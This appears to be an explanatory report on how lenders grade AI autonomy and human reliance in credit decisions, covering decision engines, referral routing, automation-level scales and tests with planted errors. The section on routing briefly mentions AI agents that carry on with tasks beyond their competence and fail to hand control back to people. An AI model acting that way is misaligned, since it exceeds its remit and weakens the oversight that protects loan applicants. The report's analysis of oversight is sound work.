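# AI autonomy and reliance as criteria for human review in credit decisions

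## How AI enters a credit decision, and what autonomy and reliance mean

Lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) at many points between a loan application and the final decision. Some systems only copy figures from a payslip into a form, while others refuse an applicant before any employee has opened the file. Regulators and lenders therefore have to decide which uses need human review, in which a person with the information, time and authority to change the result examines the case. They use two criteria, autonomy and reliance. Autonomy is what a system may do without a person acting first. Reliance is how far the final decision depends on the system's output, even when a person signs the decision.

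Autonomy and reliance tend to rise together, but in ordinary lending one can be high while the other is low. A lender that grades only one of them can put its reviewers in the wrong place.

### One application, from intake to notice

Suppose someone applies online for a personal loan of €10,000. The lender collects payslips, bank statements and an identity document, and software extracts the employer's name, net pay and existing debts from them. The lender then runs identity and fraud checks to establish whether the identity document belongs to the applicant and whether anything in the application resembles earlier frauds. In 2025, thirteen banks described their use of AI to the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that their fraud models run in real time and raise alerts, which human investigators then follow up.

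Next the lender works out affordability, which is whether the applicant's income can cover the new instalments on top of living costs and other debts. It obtains a credit score, a numerical estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, based on how earlier borrowers with similar records behaved. It also checks its lending rules, such as a minimum age or a bar on anyone with a recent insolvency. A decision engine, software that applies scores and lending rules, then returns one of three results: approve, reject or refer. A referral sends the application to a person to decide. Finally the lender notifies the applicant. The order varies between lenders, and many run several checks at once.

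Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, of the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena and the credit-data company Experian, describe a credit decision engine in *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*. In their design, a model trained on past loans estimates the probability of default or early arrears. An affordability block combines ratios, such as debt payments to income, with patterns in customers' behaviour into a single index. Yes-or-no rules screen the applicant's history with the bank and the credit bureaus. The engine also projects the loan's net present value, roughly what the lender expects to earn on it in today's money after defaults, recoveries and the cost of funding. It combines risk, affordability and profitability to classify the application as green (approve), red (reject) or yellow (manual review). In one example,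 the applicant fails because instalments would take 33% of income and the loan's projected net present value is minus €640.

Only a yellow result is designed to trigger human review, so whoever sets the thresholds between the colours also decides how many applicants a person reviews, and which ones.

These steps can use several technologies. Fixed rules are instructions that staff write out in full, such as "refuse anyone under 18". Statistical scoring models learn from past loans how much weight to give each fact about an applicant, and machine-learning versions find more complicated patterns in more data. Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary of a file or a draft explanation of a refusal. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal and can use other software to act. For example, it might detect that a bank statement is missing, request it, read it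 and update the file.

*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks in its sample score credit mainly with models based on decision trees, which split applicants into ever smaller groups through a series of questions, and that no bank lets a model keep learning after deployment. None of the banks reported using generative AI for credit scoring, and their reasons included development time, cost and trustworthiness. Singh and colleagues, who are bank supervisors, warn against generalising from so small a sample.

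Quirini and colleagues place their generative model after the engine. The model compares each result with laws and internal policies, flags conflicts and writes an explanation, but does not change the decision. If it finds no adequate source, it abstains and passes the case to a person. The researchers expect the explanations to help analysts question the engine's results, but they did not test this. A fluent justification could just as well increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

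### Where autonomy and reliance come apart

Suppose a bank forbids its software to refuse anyone. The model produces a score, and an officer opens the file and signs the decision. Over a year the officer signs 2,000 refusals, and every one follows the score. Formal autonomy is low, since nothing happens to the applicant until a person acts. But if a different score would have led the officer to sign a different decision, reliance is about as high as it can be. The signatures alone cannot establish this, because an officer who studied every file and happened to agree with the model each time would leave the same record. A lender therefore has to measure reliance in other ways.

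A tool that reminds applicants about missing documents is the opposite case. It sends thousands of messages without anyone's approval, which is a good deal of autonomy, and it has almost no bearing on who gets a loan. (That holds as long as the lender does not close applications automatically when nobody replies. If it does, an undelivered reminder can cost someone the loan.)

Reliance can also occur well before the decision. Suppose the software that reads payslips misreads a monthly income of €4,200 as €2,400. Instalments of €700 then look like 29% of income instead of 17%, and a lender with a limit of 25% refuses the loan. The software had no authority to decide anything, but if the officer checks only the ratio and never looks at the payslip, the refusal rests entirely on a misread number.

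Autonomy is what a bank permits a model to do, so the same model can have more of it at one bank than at another. Cao (2026) makes a similar point about agents in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, arguing that their capabilities are only part of the decision and that a bank must also settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

Some supervisors do not treat autonomy and reliance as separate. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, under the approach of Singapore's financial supervisor, firms assess "reliance" by considering both the autonomy granted to the system and the degree of human oversight. The officer with 2,000 signatures would lower the bank's reliance grade on a lenient reading, because a person oversees every case, but a stricter reading would give little weight to oversight that never changes anything. A lender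 working across borders has to check how each rulebook defines reliance before it copies a grade from one to another.

A "human in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, as when an officer must confirm each refusal. A "human on the loop" monitors the system while it acts and can step in, as when a risk team watches refusal rates and can switch the system off. This monitoring may catch a faulty model after a few hundred cases, but those applicants will already have been refused.

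Banks use the phrases loosely. The ECB found that at some of the 13 banks, "human in the loop" meant only explaining a credit decision to customers who asked. An employee who explains a refusal but cannot reopen it is not in the loop as defined here.

An override is a human decision that goes against the system's recommendation, whether to approve or to reject. The handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025) describes a case where an override would make sense. Most past borrowers who repaid had stable addresses, so a model marks down applicants who move often, including someone who moves because a well-paid job requires it. The model uses correlations and has no data on why the applicant moves. An officer could ask, but would need the time to do so and the authority to act on the answer.

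### What a wrong decision costs

A wrong refusal can leave an applicant without a car or a home, or with a more expensive loan from another lender. A wrong approval can be worse. Quirini and colleagues point out that a loan may be technically viable and still be likely to push the borrower into financial distress, so a lender that looks only at expected profit can approve people it should refuse.

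Discrimination is harder to see from a single file. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* describes a US campaign group's test of Upstart, an online lender, using hypothetical applicants with the same degree, job and income but different colleges. Graduates of a historically Black university and of a Hispanic-serving one faced significantly higher fees and interest than a graduate of New York University. The chapter leaves open two compatible explanations. The model may have picked up real differences in default risk caused by discrimination elsewhere in society, or it may have learned a distorted picture from its training data. Either way, a reviewer who saw only one of these applications would have had nothing to compare it with.

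AI scoring has also widened access to credit. Some applicants, such as recent immigrants, have "thin files", meaning too little credit history for a conventional score. One study of Upstart in the same chapter found that a traditional model would have rejected more than 30% of the company's funded borrowers with credit scores below 680. Returning everyone to a conventional assessment would therefore harm some applicants.

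A lender loses money when borrowers do not repay, when it turns away good customers, and when decisions are delayed. It also pays for review staff. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that AI agents at the Indiana bank cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than one.

A lender eventually learns of a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but its records usually don't reveal a wrong refusal, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Complaints and human review are among the few ways to find wrong refusals.

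### From scorecards to agents

For a long time, lenders judged consumers by "character". From the 1930s, advances in statistics let them correlate applicants' attributes with default, and scorecards turned those attributes into points. Each early scoring model was built for one business and its customers, so a department store couldn't use a bank's model. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, the US company FICO released its first "universal" score in 1989, which lenders could buy off the shelf.

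Automation spread to mortgages next. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, describe US mortgage underwriting, the assessment of whether to accept a borrower's risk, as still largely manual in the early 1990s. A wave of refinancing forced lenders to add underwriting capacity quickly. In 1993, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, rolled out CLUES, a system whose developers had derived its rules by observing expert underwriters. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, then introduced their own systems. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated the existing manual guidelines. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, released publicly in 1995, used new rules derived statistically from loan performance.

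For most conventional applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and a "caution" loan could qualify only after manual underwriting. Some lenders ran every application through one of the systems and gave their underwriters whatever it had not accepted. Credit scores also guided human review. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* records that in July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add the scores to their usual checks and to give applicants with poor scores the most rigorous scrutiny. Modern referrals work in much the same way, with people putting their effort into the cases the software flags and little into those it accepts.

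Faster processing turned out to matter less than the new rules. Freddie Mac promised a credit decision in four minutes in its documentation, according to American Banker's *Technology Offerings by Fannie and Freddie*, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that automated underwriting shortened the average time from application to closing by only about four days. To isolate the effect of the rules, they compared early adopters of the two systems within the same ZIP codes. Loans that were large relative to income rose by about 10% at lenders that had chosen Loan Prospector, and house prices rose more where those lenders had a larger market share. The software's formal autonomy was modest, since lenders still made the loans and underwriters still worked through the cautions, but lenders relied on its rules heavily enough to change how much households could borrow.

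Lenders' reliance on automated underwriting has lasted. About two-thirds of US home mortgages went through it by 2002, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan put the share that went through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system in 2023 at about the same level.

Over the past decade or so, machine learning has let lenders use data from phone records, installed apps and online shopping, and has made full automation routine for some products. Upstart supplies its models to more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the loans it enabled needed no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. That figure excludes refused applications. In Europe, banks automate small retail loans "sometimes" according to one page of the ECB's summary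 and "often" according to another, while people decide larger or more complex cases with the model's support.

Language models and agents have so far mostly taken over work around the decision. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents that shorten mortgage applications and handle routine servicing. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools score business borrowers and draft the memos that loan committees read, often at banks that have not updated their rules to match. A tool that only drafts memos has no autonomy, but its memo can still determine the outcome if the committee reads nothing else.

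*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of firms across finance were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% were piloting or using AI agents. More than half of the firms with agents were still at the pilot stage. Among traditional financial institutions, 60% worried about losing human oversight, compared with 42% of regulators. Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, reports that Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software, believes firms still need rules, testing and human review where judgment matters.

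British firms grant AI agents little formal autonomy, according to the most recent figures. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within set rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to let agents approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

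These percentages cover agents across the whole financial sector, and a low number for agents does not mean that people make the remaining credit decisions. A decision engine running a tree-based model and fixed rules can refuse an applicant in seconds without an agent. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that one in 50 uses of AI in the regulators' 2024 survey made fully autonomous decisions. That survey counted uses of AI of every kind, while the later 2% counts firms with agents, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stood still.

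## Grading how much the system does on its own

A system's function is a better starting point for grading its autonomy than the label "agent". Plain decision engines already refuse applicants, and some agents only draft memos.

### A ladder of functions

| Function | What the software can change | Who acts next | Can someone reverse it? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract data from documents | Fields in the file, such as income | Usually other software, which calculates with the figure | Easily, if someone compares the field with the document in time | A misread digit, or last year's payslip |
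| Summarise a file or draft a credit memo | What the reader learns about the case | An officer or loan committee | Yes, until they act on it | An omission, or a fluent sentence with no basis in the file |
| Flag an anomaly | The attention a file gets, sometimes its status | An investigator, if anyone has that job | Yes, once someone clears the flag | A false alarm, or a missed fraud |
| Score or recommend | The number or advice in front of whoever decides | An officer, or a rule in the engine | Yes, until someone or something acts on it | A poor estimate for an unusual applicant |
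| Escalate or route | Whether a person sees the file | The officer or the software at the end of the route | Yes for files that reach an officer, rarely for the rest | A doubtful case on the automatic path |
| Approve automatically | The lender's commitment to lend | The borrower, then the payment system | Cheaply before the contract binds, at a cost afterwards | A loan the borrower can't afford |
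| Reject automatically | The applicant's access to the loan | The applicant, who must complain or reapply | In principle, but usually only if the applicant objects | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Run the whole case as an agent | All of the above, plus the order of steps and the messages sent | A person, only where the lender or the agent has set a stop | It varies by action, and nobody can recall a sent message | Carrying on when it should have handed over |

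The order depends on how much can happen to an applicant before a person acts, not on harm or technical sophistication. Reading payslips ranks at the bottom, although one misread payslip can get an application refused, and automatic rejection ranks near the top, although a programmer can write it in one line of code. Approval and rejection could arguably swap places, but rejection ranks higher because lenders rarely learn that they wrongly refused someone.

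Reversibility needs the most care. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for AI projects at ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent, whose changes to a code repository someone can undo, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. A loan refusal falls between the two. The lender can reopen the file in seconds, but only if somebody asks, and by then it may be too late to help the applicant. So a grader should record whether the system can undo a decision, who would notice an error, and how soon.

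Banks seem most comfortable with the lower levels of autonomy. *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) quotes an accounting adviser who describes how AI handles existing loans. It refreshes the borrower's credit score, updates the value of collateral and matches terms across loan documents, while people decide how much to set aside for losses. Lenders divide the work on new applications in much the same way. The adviser also says that manual entry could cause data problems just as easily. That is fair, but software errors can be more systematic. If a tool misreads one employer's payslip layout, it may misread the payslip of everyone who works there.

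A system's grade can also change without anyone replacing the model. The generative layer that Quirini and colleagues describe explains and flags the engine's results after the fact, which puts it on the second and third rungs. They also propose a later version in which recurring mismatches between those results and the bank's policies would prompt changes to the engine's rules and thresholds. The layer would still only advise if staff approved each change, but if the thresholds changed automatically, it would help determine who is refused credit.

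### From undersea robots to AI agents

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

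Levels 5 and 6 look almost alike on a process chart but produce different results when an officer doesn't review every file. Suppose an officer must confirm every refusal before the letter goes out, which is level 5. The lender then changes the setting so that letters go out at midnight unless the officer objects, which is level 6. On a quiet day, when the officer reviews every file, the change makes no difference. On a day when the officer opens only half the files, the other half become refusals instead of staying undecided.

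A system can do some parts of a job alone and leave others to people, so a single number is too coarse to describe its autonomy. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying it out. They wanted designers to choose those levels mainly by their effects on the human operator, such as mental workload, loss of skill, and complacency, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of error.

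A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month. Its system approves 5,000 and rejects 2,000 without human review. It refers the other 3,000 to officers, recommending rejection for 1,800 and approval for 1,200.

| Stage | What the invented lender's software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads documents and fetches credit records for all 10,000 | Nothing, unless an officer opens a document |
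| Analysing | Calculates ratios and scores for all 10,000 | Nothing routine |
| Deciding | Settles 7,000 and recommends a result for 3,000 | Officers decide the 3,000 |
| Acting | Sends offers and refusals for the 7,000 at once, and for the 3,000 after a signature | Officers sign |

At the deciding stage, the referred cases are at level 4 or 5 of the 1978 scale and the others are at level 7 or higher. The gathering stage has no such split, because officers use the same machine-read figures as the engine. A policy stating that "officers decide all borderline cases" can therefore be accurate even if nobody has checked the data in those cases. If the lender moved 500 applications from automatic rejection to referral without changing the model, autonomy at the deciding stage would fall and the officers would have 17% more files.

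Many recent scales for AI agents have gone back to ranking autonomy in a single series of levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and uses the agent for help. A collaborator shares tasks with the agent, and a consultant comments on its plans. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and use an emergency off switch.

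Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. This approach suits lending well, but a lender has to treat the loan officer as the user before applying the scale. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which in a loan application could easily mean the applicant, who oversees nothing.

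Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade autonomy by the range of tasks, from a single automated task up to all tasks without oversight. They suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight, while those that act independently may need rigorous checks. This is sensible for general-purpose agents, but in credit it can lead to too little oversight. The invented lender's engine does one narrow job and follows a predefined workflow, yet it refuses 2,000 people a month without human review.

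Zheng and colleagues use two scales where others use one. Five capability levels describe what a system can do, and five allowed levels describe what the organisation permits. At the lowest allowed level, A1, a person calls the software for one bounded task. At A2 it advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, and at A5 it operates under a policy without routine intervention. Failures also differ by level. At A2 bad advice makes a person's decision worse, at A3 the system itself takes an unwanted action, and at A4 the fault more often lies in how people specified the goal.

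Zheng and colleagues first set a ceiling based on the system's capability, then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it. Their table fits lending badly in one respect, because it caps a stand-alone pattern-recognition model at A1. A conventional credit-scoring model appears to be such a model, but when it is connected to a rejection rule and a letter generator, the combined system operates much closer to A5. Zheng and colleagues partly address this, since they want the allowed level to cover the system in its full operating environment. A lender should therefore grade the model, the rules and the outgoing notices together.

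Permission is harder to separate from capability in testing than in theory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, observes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose an alternative. A tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and continues increasing human involvement until the agent passes a set accuracy threshold. The agent's grade is the least involvement it needs to pass. But an agent can fail the unassisted round because it stopped to ask for approval or because it got the task wrong, and the tester can tell which only by checking the logs. A bank that wants to know what an agent may do can start more simply by checking the permissions in its own software.

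The position paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that people cede more control as a system becomes more autonomous. This is close to true by definition within one stage of a credit decision, but it may not hold across stages. For example, a lender could fully automate document collection and have officers use the hours saved to reopen refusals, which would give people more control over outcomes than before.

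### When a flag works as a decision

In principle, a flag only calls for attention. Fannie Mae's mortgage software, Desktop Underwriter, comes close to this. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, its red-flag messages alert lenders to possible inconsistencies, such as when a property database indicates that a house may be a manufactured home but the application doesn't mention it. The messages do not affect the underwriting recommendation. The guide adds that the absence of messages does not mean Fannie Mae has accepted the file's data, so an officer cannot assume that an unflagged file is clean.

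Suppose a lender freezes every flagged application until an investigator clears it, and the investigators have time for only two thirds of them. The remaining applications expire after 30 days. No one refused those applicants, and the lender's statistics will probably count them as withdrawn, but the flag kept them from getting a loan. Although the software is only permitted to flag anomalies, its effective place on the ladder is automatic rejection.

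A Dutch court considered a related problem in a case about SyRI, a government system that searched linked records for signs of welfare fraud and submitted risk reports on individuals. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the court agreed that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person, but not a legal one. The court did not decide whether the system made automated decisions in the sense of data-protection law. A fraud flag at a bank can likewise affect the person it names, even if it only prompts others to look.

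### Routing, and the long history of "refer"

The invented lender's engine selects 3,000 files for officers to decide and leaves 7,000 that no officer will see, including 2,000 refusals. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* calls attention to this kind of selective automation, in which a process can have adequate human input overall and still leave a subset of people with none. The invented lender could truthfully report that people decide 30% of its cases, even though no officer saw those 2,000 refusals.

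Organisations tend to describe routing as administration. When campaigners went to court over a "streaming" tool the UK Home Office used on visa applications, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* records that the Home Office pledged to stop using it in August 2020, before the case could be heard. The reply holds if different teams gave every file the same examination, but not if some files got a full examination and others a glance, because the tool then determined how carefully each file was reviewed.

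For about three decades, US mortgage lenders have worked with software that refers some applications to human underwriters. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, provides a scorecard called TOTAL. *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which runs the FHA, lists two results. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions. "Refer" means that a qualified underwriter must assess it. The lender may not deny a loan solely on TOTAL's assessment.

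The FHA has even used a debt limit to send applications to human review rather than decide them. From April 2013, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required a "Refer" for borrowers with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. If the scorecard returned "Accept" anyway, the lender had to downgrade the result by hand.

Desktop Underwriter's equivalent is called "Refer with Caution", and it gives the applicant less. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), the lender should check that it recorded income, assets and debts accurately, look for errors in the credit report, ask whether unusual circumstances explain past arrears, and resubmit corrected data. If the result stands, the lender "may" underwrite the loan manually, where the product allows it. A lender with no manual underwriters can stop there. So the same word, "refer", can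 stand for a compulsory human assessment or for something not far from a rejection, and a grader has to find out whether anyone is obliged to pick the file up. (Resubmission has its own complication. An unusually high number of resubmissions can itself trigger a red-flag message, as a possible sign that someone is manipulating the data.)

With these scorecards, staff write the routing rules in advance. An agent that runs a whole case may have to judge when it can't handle the case. Mirsky's scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) runs from L0, no autonomy, to L5, full autonomy, and from L3 the agent decides when to transfer control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at L2. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Newer agents may do better than those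 of February 2026, but a lender still has to test whether an agent recognises its limits, because the lender can't tell from a log with no requests for help whether the agent needed any.

### How modest tools add up to a refusal

The payslip reader in the earlier example misreads a monthly income of €4,200 as €2,400. Suppose the applicant's debt payments, including the new loan, come to €1,050 a month, and the invented lender automatically rejects anyone whose debt ratio (debt payments divided by income) exceeds 40%.

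- With the true income, the ratio is 1,050 ÷ 4,200 = 25%, and the applicant passes comfortably.
- With the misread income, it is 1,050 ÷ 2,400 = 43.75%, and the engine sends a refusal.

Every component except the reader worked correctly. The calculator divided the numbers it received, and the rule applied the lender's policy to the result.

The damage from such an error depends on where the limit lies. With payments of €1,050, the ratio crosses 40% at an income of 1,050 ÷ 0.40 = €2,625. If the software swaps two other digits and reads €4,020, the ratio rises only to about 26% and the outcome doesn't change. The software's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many applicants it harms. The lender needs to know how often errors move applicants across a limit, and in which direction. If the software reads an income of €2,400 as €4,200, the applicant gets a loan that the policy was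 meant to prevent.

The limits that most affect credit decisions may not be the legal ones. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, analysed more than 30 million US applications for home-purchase mortgages from 2018 to 2024. The legal debt-to-income threshold of 43% made little difference to denials, but denial rates jumped by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50%. A small misreading of income can therefore matter more near 50% than a large one elsewhere.

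A chain can also refuse someone without containing a rejection rule. Suppose the document reader can't read a blurred payslip and records it as missing. A reminder tool asks the applicant for the document, the applicant resends the same photograph, and after 14 days a housekeeping script closes the file. The developers may never have thought of that script as part of the credit decision.

Binns and Veale describe how automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes even when a person is involved at the end, and how attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for Jotwell, adds that automation bias makes this worse.

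A workable rule is to follow a file from the first document to the outcome and find the highest grade of autonomy it reaches before a person checks the relevant facts. Every tool that feeds that outcome unchecked takes the same grade. At the invented lender, the payslip reader grades as automatic rejection for the 2,000 and as a recommendation for the 1,800, provided the officers do look at the payslips. This is stricter than grading each tool separately, and vendors may object that their product only reads documents. Some rules, including the EU's AI Act, do treat narrow tasks more lightly, and a lender can record the tool's own function alongside the chain's grade before it assigns a supervisor's risk tier. But recording only the function leaves responsibility for the refusal unassigned.

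The rule also shows where to put an inexpensive check. Comparing the extracted income with the salary credited on the bank statement, for all 10,000 applications, would catch the €2,400 figure before any later step uses it. An officer at the end sees only the 3,000 applications that the engine refers, which don't include this applicant's.

After the field is corrected, someone also has to rerun the calculation that led to the refusal. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* has a similar requirement for loans. When a quality check finds data outside the permitted tolerances, the lender must establish whether the loan is still eligible with the corrected figures, through a new software recommendation or manual underwriting. That check starts from loans that lenders have delivered to Fannie Mae, so it would miss the applicant who was refused a loan after €4,200 became €2,400.

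## Measuring how much the lender relies on the output

A lender can determine a system's autonomy from its permissions. Reliance is harder to establish because it depends on what officers do with the output, and a job description or signature shows only who was supposed to decide.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this problem in recruitment, where most employers believed their scoring tools only supported hiring managers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every score but concentrates on "green" candidates, may look at some "amber" ones, and only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement, even though a person clicked on each one. A loan officer with the same habit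 would rely almost entirely on the system for recommended rejections and much less for recommended approvals, so a lender needs to measure reliance separately for each.

Formal authority can be just as misleading. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document by the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to change it in the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists wrong assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that operators have the authority to decide.

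### Measures from ordinary records

The invented lender's officers decide 3,000 referred files a month. Suppose they spend 250 hours on these files and overturn 18 of the 1,800 recommended rejections and 60 of the 1,200 recommended approvals.

| Measure | Formula | Invented lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the recommendation ÷ decisions with a recommendation | 2,922 ÷ 3,000 = 97.4% | Deference and independent agreement look the same |
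| Override rate towards approval | Approvals against a recommended rejection ÷ recommended rejections | 18 ÷ 1,800 = 1% | It depends on how many recommendations were wrong |
| Override rate towards rejection | Rejections against a recommended approval ÷ recommended approvals | 60 ÷ 1,200 = 5% | The lender never learns whether these applicants would have repaid |
| Time per file | Review time ÷ files reviewed | 250 hours ÷ 3,000 = 5 minutes | An average hides the files that nobody read |
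| Share of decisions that use the output | Decisions in which the engine or an officer had the output ÷ all decisions | 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100% | A glance counts as much as an automatic refusal |
| Fallback capacity | Applications staff could decide without the system ÷ applications received | 333 ÷ 10,000 = 3.3% | It measures dependence on the service, not deference in a given case |

Researchers also use the agreement rate, which they call the "agreement fraction". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, points out that this rate does not measure whether people were right to agree. To measure that, a study has to count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) separately.

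The AP acknowledges that no single review time is adequate for every decision, but a lender can compare the time officers take with the time the checks require. If opening a payslip and comparing it with the bank statement takes three minutes, an officer who signs a refusal after 40 seconds can't have done it. A long review is weaker evidence that the checks were done, since the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

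The fallback figure assumes that a fully manual decision takes 45 minutes, so 250 hours would cover 333 applications. If the system failed for a month, the lender would have to hire people, delay almost all decisions or stop lending. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests that organisations keep the option of moving to a hybrid or manual process. The fallback figure also assumes that officers can still assess an application unaided. A lender that has used recommendations for years should test this with real files before relying on the figure.

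### Eighteen overrides in 1,800

The 1% override rate is statistically quite precise. If the same process kept producing files, the long-run rate would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.5%. But it says almost nothing about the quality of the review, because it mixes the model's errors with the officers' ability to find them:

overrides = wrong recommendations × share caught + correct recommendations × share wrongly overturned

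Assume, for simplicity, that officers never overturn a correct rejection. Two very different teams can then produce the same 18 overrides.

| | Attentive team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong rejections caught | 85% | 20% |
| Wrong rejections among the 1,800 | About 21 | 90 |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Applicants still wrongly refused | About 3 | 72 |

Officers who check nothing could also reach 18 if they reopened only the files of applicants who phoned to complain. If some overrides reversed correct rejections, the number of errors caught would be even lower.

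A lender can plant errors to test whether its officers check the system's recommendations or simply accept them. It prepares 100 files in which the system wrongly recommends rejection, mixes them into the officers' normal work, and counts how many the officers overturn. If one team overturns 85 and another overturns 20, the second team relies more on the system, even if both teams have the same override rate in their normal work.

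The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a similar exercise, in which anomalies are planted regularly and operators' accuracy and speed in responding are recorded. It recommends only tests that harm neither the operators' performance nor individuals. A lender should therefore use fictional applicants or old, closed files, and ensure that no test decision affects a real person. The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

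The design of the test affects the score. Officers who see an error in every second file will look harder than officers who see one in 80, so the lender should spread the planted files thinly over several weeks. The test also needs applications known to have been rejected correctly, because a team that overturned every rejection would catch all 100 errors. Some errors are also easier to test for than others. A payslip that shows €4,200 beside an extracted income of €2,400 has a clear right answer, but nobody can be sure whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, raise the same problem for fairness, where competing definitions leave testers without an agreed answer. A high catch rate for misread payslips is therefore no evidence that officers would notice discrimination.

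A test of 100 files gives a useful but rough estimate of the catch rate. For a catch rate p in a test of n files, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

- For 85 caught, the margin is about 7 percentage points, which gives a range of 78% to 92%.
- For 20 caught, it is about 8 points, which gives 12% to 28%.

The two ranges are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could explain a five-point difference between scores of 85 and 80, because the margin on that difference is more than 10 points. The simple formula is unreliable for a test of 20 files. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives a range of 64% to 95% for a score of 17 out of 20.

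These margins assume the 100 results are independent, but they are not if a few officers handle all the files. Suppose five officers receive 20 planted errors each, and four of them catch all 20 while the fifth catches five. The team scores 85%, but applicants whose files go to the fifth officer have little protection. The lender should look at each officer's results, although 20 files each are too few to rank the officers precisely.

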